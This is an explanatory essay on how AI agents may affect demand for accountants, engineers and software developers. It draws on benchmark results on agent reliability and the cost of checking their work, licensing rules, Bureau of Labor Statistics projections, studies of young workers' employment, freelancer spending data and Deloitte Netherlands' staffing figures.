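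Agents are much more consistent on easy questions, but still not as consistent as a calculator. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. On average, those five models got all four variants right four times each in 86% of groups.

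If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because a model tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every attempt. Running an agent twice and comparing the answers would therefore miss many of its mistakes.

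People are unreliable too. Those who tried the original question in each group, with pen and paper but no other tools, got 90.8% right, less than the best models got on the whole set. This was despite Kelly and colleagues choosing questions that earlier models had failed and keeping only those that at least three of four people solved. No person was asked sixteen times, though, so the test doesn't show how consistent each person is. The models weren't allowed tools either, so the test is weak evidence of how well an agent handles arithmetic, which it can pass to a program. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, a more serious weakness for an engineer's agent, which has to read drawings.

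The time lost to an agent's mistakes depends on how long it takes to find them. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, checking an agent's version takes 10 minutes and catches any mistake, and the person then redoes any failed task from scratch. If the agent is right a fraction p of the time, the person averages 10 + 60(1 − p) minutes per task. The first three success rates below are OpenAI's from October.

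| Agent is right | Person's average time | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55 minutes | 8% |
| 46% | 42 minutes | 29% |
| 79% | 23 minutes | 62% |
| 97% | 12 minutes | 80% |

If checking took 30 minutes instead of 10, using an agent with a 46% success rate would take more time than it saved. As long as each task needs a 10-minute check, the person's share of the work can't fall below a sixth, however good the agent becomes. The need for checking is the best reason to think that accountants and engineers are still some way from the nearly complete automation that removes jobs even when demand is strong.

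The check itself might get cheaper, though, especially in engineering, where conventional software can do some of it. In *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed changes to building designs, while a physics program calculated the effects of wind, earthquakes and weight and decided whether to accept each design. When a language model made that decision instead, 58% of the designs it accepted broke the rules. The physics program was much more reliable, but it didn't check everything. When it made the decision, only 24% to 36% of the designs, depending on the language model, passed all the further checks for earthquakes, wind and whether the beams had buildable proportions.

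Accounting has fewer such tests. A program can confirm that the two sides of a ledger balance, but they can balance even when entries are in the wrong accounts, as they did in the law firm's records.

### Can people move to work that AI can't do?

When the spreadsheet took over recalculation, accountants spent more time on what-if questions. That work was safe because the spreadsheet would never be able to suggest a question or explain an answer to a client. An AI agent can attempt both, and it can also attempt work in other professions that people might move to. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first in accounting (71.5%), first in a test of legal work (27.4%) and fourth in physical engineering (40.6%). Some kinds of work are clearly harder for it than others, but an accountant who retrained as a lawyer would still be in a field where the same model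 is available and improving.

AI is improving quickly, although the pace is hard to measure. On a test of long tasks from banking, consulting and law, the best agent completed 24.0% correctly on its first try in January, according to *APEX-Agents* (2026). By November, the best score on Mercor's leaderboard was 84.2%. If the later score gives credit for partly correct work, as Mercor's accounting scores do, the real improvement was smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, someone who spent those ten months retraining for tasks that agents failed in January might have found that agents could do many of them by November.

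Autor and Thompson compare this with chess and Go, where for a short time a person and a program together could beat either one alone. Then the programs improved until the human partner added nothing. They suspect the same may be happening in customer service. Chess is an extreme case, because every game has a clear winner and a program can practise against itself millions of times. An accountant who helps a family decide whether to sell its business gets no such clear result, and may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

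Autor and Thompson also give reasons for optimism, calling it a fallacy to assume that new kinds of expertise will run out. About 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, and few people in 1940 could have predicted them. But they add that new expertise usually benefits people other than those who lost their old work, much as accounting degrees did little for a 50-year-old bookkeeper. They are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040.

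The most likely new task is supervising AI agents, and AI can already do part of that too. In the accounting test, a language model marked the answers and agreed with human experts on 97% of the criteria. This was much easier because accountants had already written down what a correct answer should contain. Deciding on those criteria is harder to automate than checking answers against them, but it also takes fewer people.

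### Licences and signatures

AI, like a calculator, does not sign audits. American states license professional engineers and certified public accountants, and the law generally requires a licensed person to approve the design of a public bridge or the audit of a listed company, so that someone is responsible if, say, the bridge falls down. The people who build engineering agents mostly accept this. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) puts people in charge of its two agents and requires human approval for what the agents learn from use. *StructureClaw* (2026), a system for structural engineers, comes with a statement that it does not replace professional judgement.

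Requiring a licensed engineer's signature by law protects the job of the engineer who signs, but not necessarily the jobs of the colleagues who did the work. Suppose a bridge design takes 200 hours, of which a licensed engineer spends 20 on the final review. The law reserves those 20 hours for the engineer, but an AI agent could take over much of the other 180. Something like this happened to drafters, who lost most of their work to computers while engineers went on approving the drawings. The review might well take longer if the engineer has never worked with the people or programs that produced the design, and an engineer whose licence is at stake has good reason to be slow.

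Much of the work in both professions needs no licence. Manufacturers can usually employ unlicensed engineers to design their products, and nobody has to certify the bakery's monthly accounts. Bookkeeping clerks, who lost the most jobs to earlier software, have no licence to protect them.

It is also unclear who will be qualified to sign off on work in twenty years. People learn to review work by first doing it, and junior staff do many of the tasks that AI agents are best at. Autor and Thompson argue that automating routine code makes senior software engineers more productive by removing a distraction, but writing that code is the main skill juniors have to offer. They point out that employers can't all rely on hiring people trained by other firms. They expect apprenticeships, or something like medical residencies, to fill the gap, though someone would have to pay for them.

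### Could clients do without the professional?

A spreadsheet was most useful to someone who already understood accounts. An AI agent accepts requests in ordinary English, so the bakery's owner could ask it to close the books instead of calling an accountant. Typists lost their work in a similar way when word processors let managers type for themselves. Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower the barriers to professional work, for example by letting nurses diagnose conditions that only doctors diagnose now. They compare this to Uber's effect on taxi driving and think it could benefit customers and many workers at the expense of established professionals.

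The maker of QuickBooks promised much the same in the 1990s, but the number of accountants kept growing. The tests of AI agents also make self-service look easier than it is, because professionals wrote the requests. In the law-firm task, the agent was told to verify whether certain costs "were capitalized" and others expensed. An owner who knew to ask that would already know a good deal of accounting. Benchek and colleagues also left out every task in which the agent would have had to ask a question, which they say real accountants do constantly.

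An untrained client would also have trouble noticing a bad answer. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, most wrong answers came with no warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. A bakery that pays an accountant therefore has a reason to keep doing so. For a bakery that could never afford one, an imperfect agent may still be better than no help at all, and using it takes no work away from anybody.

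### Speed and cost

Seven years after VisiCalc went on sale, accountants at some firms were still working on paper. Early users had to buy a computer first. An office can start using an AI agent with the computers and accounting software it already has. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system for large companies with separate agents for preparing accruals, matching invoices between subsidiaries and finding errors before the close.

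The fastest adoption on record is at OpenAI. Its agents were doing less work than its human researchers in June 2026 and about 3.1 times as much by the company's September progress report, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Few other employers will move that fast, because OpenAI builds the agents and its staff know better than anyone how to use them. The large offices that Weinberg studied in the 1950s took nearly three years to plan and install a computer. Buying an agent is far quicker, but a company still has to learn which work to trust it with, and an accounting department that closes its books monthly can test an agent on that task only once a month.

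Price may slow the spread of some AI agents. A pocket calculator cost almost nothing to use once bought, whereas an agent costs money each time it works. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers at OpenAI have run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. When Benchek and colleagues allowed up to $50 a task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used $32 on average and a rival, Muse Spark 1.1, used $5, for scores within four points of each other. If the task would take an accountant two hours at $50 an hour, the first model costs about a third as much as the accountant and the second about a twentieth. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.5, automation could not add jobs once the machine cost more than about 15% of the old price, so the choice between two models with similar scores could determine whether automation could add jobs.

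Speed matters most to the people whose work disappears. The number of American bookkeeping clerks fell by about a third between 1983 and 2010, slowly enough for retirement to cover the fall over the whole period. If AI caused the same percentage fall in five years, the number of clerks would drop by about 8% a year. Retirement, at around 2.5% a year, would cover less than a third of that, and the rest would have to come from people changing jobs or losing them.

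## What has happened to accountants and engineers since generative AI arrived?

The United States had more accountants in 2024 than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the number of software developers was still rising in 2025. People in their early twenties have done worse, at least in the jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could do or speed up the largest share of tasks. AI is probably part of the reason, though the market for these jobs had begun to weaken months before ChatGPT. There is little sign yet of the effect the spreadsheet story would predict, which is that customers buy much more accounting because AI has made it cheaper.

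### The official counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how many jobs each occupation has, including self-employment, as the starting point for its ten-year projections.

| Occupation | Earlier count | Latest count | Projected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,449,800 (2021) | 1,579,800 (2024) | +5% to 2034 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | | 1,532,400 (2025) | −6% to 2035 |
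| Software developers | 1,693,800 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) | +10% to 2035 |
| Architecture and engineering jobs | | | +6.8% to 2035 |
| All occupations | | 170.3 million (2025) | +3.5% to 2035 |

The number of accountants rose by 130,000, or 9%, in three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a page of its careers guide called *Accountants and Auditors* (2022), had projected a gain of only about 81,000 for the whole decade to 2031. Much of the rise was probably a recovery from the pandemic, since total employment grew by 7% to 8% over the same period.

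Household figures are weaker, as they were for the years after 2019. Data USA's *Accountants & auditors*, which presents census data, lists about 1.93 million accountants in 2014 and 1.71 million in 2024. Most of that 11% fall may have come before generative AI.

Pay gives little support to the idea that employers were competing hard for accountants. Accountants' median pay rose about 8%, from $77,250 in 2021 to $83,680 in May 2025, while consumer prices rose about 19%. Most Americans' pay also lagged behind prices in those years, but in the last of them the median accountant's pay rose 2.4%, less than the 3.0% rise for the median worker. More accountants working at lower real pay could mean that supply grew faster than demand, which is hard to reconcile with companies' complaints that they can't find accountants.

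The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* counts about 1.5 million clerks in 2025. Employers reported roughly that many in 2022, but that figure excluded the self-employed, so the number of clerks may have fallen slightly but has not collapsed. The number of software developer jobs rose by 24,000 between 2024 and 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

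Recent research covers engineers much less than programmers and accountants. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects architecture and engineering jobs, a group that also includes drafters and technicians, to grow about twice as fast as jobs in general. AI may be helping engineers by increasing the need for power stations and cables, which they design, rather than by making their work cheaper. The Bureau expects jobs in utilities to grow by 9.8% and jobs in one branch of electrical equipment manufacturing by 25.9%, partly because data centres need electricity. If this raises demand for engineers, it will be for the same reason that defence contracts did in the 1960s, which is that a customer with a lot of money wants things built.

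### What the projections assume

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects more jobs for accountants, engineers and developers despite AI. This gives less support for optimism about AI than it seems to, because the Bureau largely assumes that productivity and technology will advance much as they have in the past, which is the point in dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau says it adjusts for AI "conservatively", where it finds convincing evidence of a change. It also warns that AI may make technology progress faster than before, and that its projections describe what would happen if its assumptions held and are not meant as forecasts.

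A later edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* says that AI will automate some routine tasks and make accountants more efficient, but will not reduce overall demand for them, because advice and analysis will become a more prominent part of the job. It attributes the projected growth to a larger economy, global business and complicated tax rules. The projection may turn out to be right, but it relies on the same reasoning as the argument from spreadsheets, so it is not independent support for that argument.

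The projection for clerks looks especially cautious. The Bureau expects their jobs to fall by 6% in ten years, or about 0.6% a year. That would be a slower decline in the decade of AI agents than the household survey showed while small firms were buying QuickBooks. Part of the difference comes from the choice of survey, since employers never reported as steep a fall as households did.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has already lowered its growth forecast for developers. Its previous projections had their numbers growing by 16% in ten years, and its latest have them growing by 10%, which means about 93,000 fewer new jobs. The Bureau still expects AI to add to demand for developers, because people have to build AI products and protect computer networks. Its outlook for office support as a whole hardly changed, from a fall of 3.9% to one of 4.0%. In *Artificial intelligence, information technology,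 and employment, 2024–34*, the Bureau expected declines in office jobs including procurement clerks, legal secretaries and customer service representatives.

*Australian accounting workforce set to expand by 2030, research finds* (Umesh, 2026) reports a similar forecast for Australia, where the accounting and finance workforce is expected to grow faster than the labour market as a whole.

### Firms and accountants that use AI

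The largest study of AI in accounting covers the years before generative AI could have had much effect. Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore, Stephen Glaeser and Jens Böke analysed more than 76 million job postings by about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023. They treated postings that asked for both accounting and AI skills as a sign that the company was building AI into its accounting. This AI was mostly machine learning and older language software, such as programs that sort documents or flag unusual transactions.

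UNC Kenan-Flagler reports that companies posted about five fewer jobs requiring accounting skills for each such specialist they hired, including about two fewer traditional posts such as auditor or tax specialist. Companies that used more AI in accounting also filed their annual reports about five days sooner and paid about $425,000 less for their audits. Their tax forecasts became slightly more accurate, and they corrected their published accounts no more often, so the savings don't seem to have come from careless work.

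But postings are an imperfect measure of jobs, because a company can advertise less when fewer accountants are leaving, or advertise one post and hire three people. Causation could also run the other way, with firms automating because accountants are expensive, as Baksy found for earlier accounting software. AI roles were also few, making up less than 3% of postings in every area of accounting. The study is good evidence that automation can reduce a firm's need for accountants without harming its accounts, but it doesn't show how much generative AI has done so.

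For *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and combined the answers with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. They spent about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry and more on talking to clients and checking quality. Firms that used AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed ledgers.

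If every accountant could support 55% more clients and the number of clients stayed the same, the country would need about 35% fewer accountants, but no such drop has happened. One reason is that accountants who take up a new tool early may have been faster or busier to begin with, so AI probably doesn't account for the whole 55%. Time shifted from data entry towards clients, as it did with the spreadsheet in Goldstein's broadcast. This is the most encouraging result here for accountants who already have clients, but many juniors are hired to do data entry.

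Danish records suggest that the effect on accountants' pay and hours was tiny at first. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants and software developers, to official data on their earnings. Many of these workers were using chatbots by 2024, yet the paper ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on earnings or hours. The workers had chatbots rather than today's agents, so the result is already out of date as a guide to how AI can affect a job.

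### Young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first published in August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found a much larger effect by looking at young workers. They used payroll records from ADP, which pays the staff of many thousands of American employers. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI and compared young workers in the most and least exposed jobs at the same company in the same month. This comparison removes the effect of a company-wide hiring freeze.

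Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed jobs. It also fell in absolute terms, by about 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older people in the same jobs rose by 6% to 9%. Young software developers saw the largest drop, of nearly a fifth. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners rather than paying them less.

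Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, found a similar pattern in Britain, which he described to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He counted a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it took, then scored each occupation by its tasks and each firm by its occupations. More and less exposed firms had followed similar trends until ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, the more exposed firms hired fewer people, employed fewer juniors and paid lower salaries. Nearly all of this happened in well-paid industries and occupations, and exposure made no visible difference in low-paid ones.

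Klein Teeselink does not think this proves that AI is doing the juniors' work. Firms may have stopped hiring because they don't know whether they will need those people in a few years. An accounting firm that expects AI to prepare tax returns by 2029 has little reason to spend three years training a graduate to do it, even if the software can't do it today. In that case, AI would have eliminated the job without automating any of the work. Firms that are only waiting could start hiring again, but firms whose software already does the work have no need to.

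*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a household survey gives a result of about the same size as ADP's payroll data. The confirmation is useful because ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) summarises a study that found the opposite across American states and industries. The sectors most exposed to language models gained jobs and raised pay relative to others, particularly for younger and more educated workers. Both results could be true, because an industry can expand while the young people in its most exposed occupations lose out, just as accounting firms can grow without employing more accountants.

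### Interest rates, over-hiring and dates

The main objection to blaming generative AI is that it reached the public at the end of 2022, which was a bad year for exposed jobs anyway. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. Technology companies found that they had hired too many people during the pandemic. A change in American tax law that took effect in 2022 made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years instead of taking it at once. All three would hit programmers hard, and programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI.

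*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) supports this objection with data. In American unemployment-insurance records, the risk of becoming unemployed began to rise in exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also less likely than earlier ones to start in an exposed job. Something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline, but the dates don't rule out that AI then prolonged it. The gap in the payroll data was still there in mid-2025, well after the Federal Reserve had begun to cut rates again, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

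*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* includes a more direct test, which repeats the comparison without the one-fifth of jobs most sensitive to interest rates.

| Measure | Household survey | Employers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs, without the most rate-sensitive fifth | about −11% | about −18% |
| Standard error, in percentage points (approximate) | 6 | 4 |
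| Young workers in rate-sensitive jobs, ignoring exposure | about +10% | about −3% |

If interest rates had caused the gap, removing the rate-sensitive jobs should have shrunk it to almost nothing, and young people in those jobs should have done clearly worse than others. Neither happened. But the sorting may not have picked out the jobs that higher rates hurt, because total employment in the rate-sensitive fifth fell by only about 3% relative to other jobs between 2022 and 2024, and even that figure is uncertain. The test was also designed after the main results were known. It makes interest rates less likely to explain the whole gap, but they could still explain part of it.

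The studies' results also differ because they measure different things. The Danish comparison covers the earnings and hours of people in work, so it leaves out graduates whom nobody hired. Totals for a whole occupation miss most of the effect on beginners, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of any profession. The number of accountants could keep rising for years while firms hired fewer graduates. The Bureau expects about 124,200 openings for accountants a year, only about 7,300 of them from growth. The rest come from people leaving, and employers can leave some of those posts empty, as the first offices with computers did in the 1950s.

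The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, new in August 2026, combine five existing measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Three estimate what AI no better than that of mid-2023 could do in each job, and the other two use records of what people ask Anthropic's and Microsoft's models to do. All five treat a job as a list of separate tasks, so they don't account for cases in which one task delays all the others. The Bureau warns users not to read a high score as a forecast of job losses.

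A single score also doesn't show which tasks AI can do. Autor and Thompson argue that an occupation's pay should rise if it loses its easy tasks, but not if it loses its hard ones. Klein Teeselink and Dan Carey found early signs of this with AI. Pay rose in jobs where AI could do the easy tasks, relative to jobs where it could do the same number of hard ones. A study that sorts jobs only by the number of exposed tasks averages these two kinds of job together, so its result depends on which kind is more common in its sample.

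### Freelancers

Companies can stop using freelancers much faster than they can shrink a department, so freelance work may show AI's effects early. Ryan Stevens works for Ramp, which provides cards and payment software to many American businesses, so he could see what thousands of firms spent between 2021 and 2025. He compared their spending on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr with their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic.

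Freelance marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on marketplaces three years later. The firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending.

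Stevens takes this to mean that AI does the work at a small fraction of the price. The three-cent figure probably exaggerates the saving. The sample includes only firms that were using freelancers in the first half of 2022, and many of them would have finished their projects and stopped anyway. The firms that relied on freelancers most had spent even more on them at the end of 2021, so their spending may already have been falling. In the next group of firms, the figure was 30 cents. Stevens also leaves out AI bought from Google or Microsoft and the wages of the staff who run the AI.

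AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the freelancers' share fell, so most of the added AI spending did not replace freelancers. Some of it may have replaced employees or other software, and some may have paid for work that nobody would have commissioned before. Stevens does not pursue what this might suggest about demand.

### A shrinking accounting firm

In the financial year 2025/26, revenue at Deloitte's Dutch firm rose by 1.4%, to €1.43 billion, while its average workforce fell by 4.2%, from 7,328 full-time posts to 7,017. The Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, which first reported the figures, found that the loss was mainly among people under 30. Colliander (2026), in *Deloitte tappar hundratals unga*, went through the annual report and found several causes other than AI, although the figures look at first like a clear case of AI replacing juniors.

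Offshoring may also explain some of the fall in client-facing staff at Deloitte. The firm attributes the fall to efficiency gains from its global delivery network as well as to technology. The network, which has centres in India, South Africa and Egypt, did a larger share of the firm's hours than the year before. If work moves from a trainee in Rotterdam to a trainee in Cairo, the effect on the Dutch figures is the same as if software had taken it over. Hans Honig, the chief executive, has rejected the idea that the cuts are a direct effect of AI.

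Weak demand is another explanation. The division that advises on strategy, risk and transactions lost 11.1% of its revenue and 205 of its 1,238 posts, about two-thirds of all the posts the firm lost. The rest of Deloitte Netherlands lost only 1.7% of its posts, although its revenue grew. That smaller decline is what remains for AI and offshoring to explain, and the accounts don't break it down further.

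Staff turnover, counting both voluntary and involuntary departures, also rose from 17.7% to 22.9%, so a cut in graduate recruitment can't be the full explanation. The firm's annual report lists lost jobs and income among the possible harms of the AI it recommends to clients, but a few pages later it states that the firm's own investment in AI is not about replacing people.

American evidence on junior accountants is thinner. *Accounting's big 'wake-up call'* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that BambooHR, which sells personnel software, found that companies hired three senior people in accounting and finance for every beginner. Without the ratio for earlier years, this doesn't show that anything has changed. Justin Judd, the company's finance chief, says senior accountants can now use AI for work they would once have handed to a junior, which could plausibly have shifted hiring toward senior people.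 Gans's model of how employers divide up tasks predicts the same thing. A third of new recruits in these fields quit within a year, which Judd attributes partly to confusion about what an entry-level job now involves.

### Has cheaper work brought more work?

There is some evidence that AI has made accounting cheaper, but very little that customers have responded by buying more of it.

Audits are the best-documented case, but demand for them has little room to grow because a company needs only one a year. Companies that paid less for their audits may have spent the savings on other services, including other kinds of accounting, but De la Parra and her colleagues did not track that spending.

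Since 2021, employment at American accounting firms has grown about as fast as total US employment, but few of the new jobs went to accountants. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* reports that the firms had 1.09 million jobs in 2025, up 8.8% over the period.

| At US accounting firms | 2025 | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 1,091,370 | +88,100 (+8.8%) |
| Accountants and auditors | 330,500 | +3,930 (+1.2%) |
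| Average pay, all jobs | $93,230 | +21.6% |
| Average pay, accountants and auditors | $96,270 | +11.1% |

The firms hired mainly in sales, finance, technology, project management and data science. So clients may well be buying more from accounting firms, but the work seems to need people other than accountants. Accountants' pay at these firms also rose less than prices, which would be surprising if their skills had become the bottleneck. Since the comparison starts in 2021, some of the shift must have happened before generative AI.

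Nearly all of the national growth in accountants was therefore in companies, government and other organisations that keep their own accounts. A Jevons effect would be hardest to see there. A hospital's finance department doesn't sell its forecasts, so they have no price, and there is no count of how many it produces. If the hospital hires another accountant, it may be because managers are asking for ten times as many forecasts as in 2021, or because the hospital got bigger.

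Software is the more promising place to look for rising demand, and the number of developers was still growing in 2025. Klein Teeselink no longer writes his own code and thinks the amount of code in the world might grow a hundredfold, with a great need for engineers to check it. But he also says that economists know little about which jobs have elastic demand, and he considers this one of the field's large open questions. Answering it for accountants would require records of what firms charge for a tax return or a month-end close and how many they sell, which job counts don't include.
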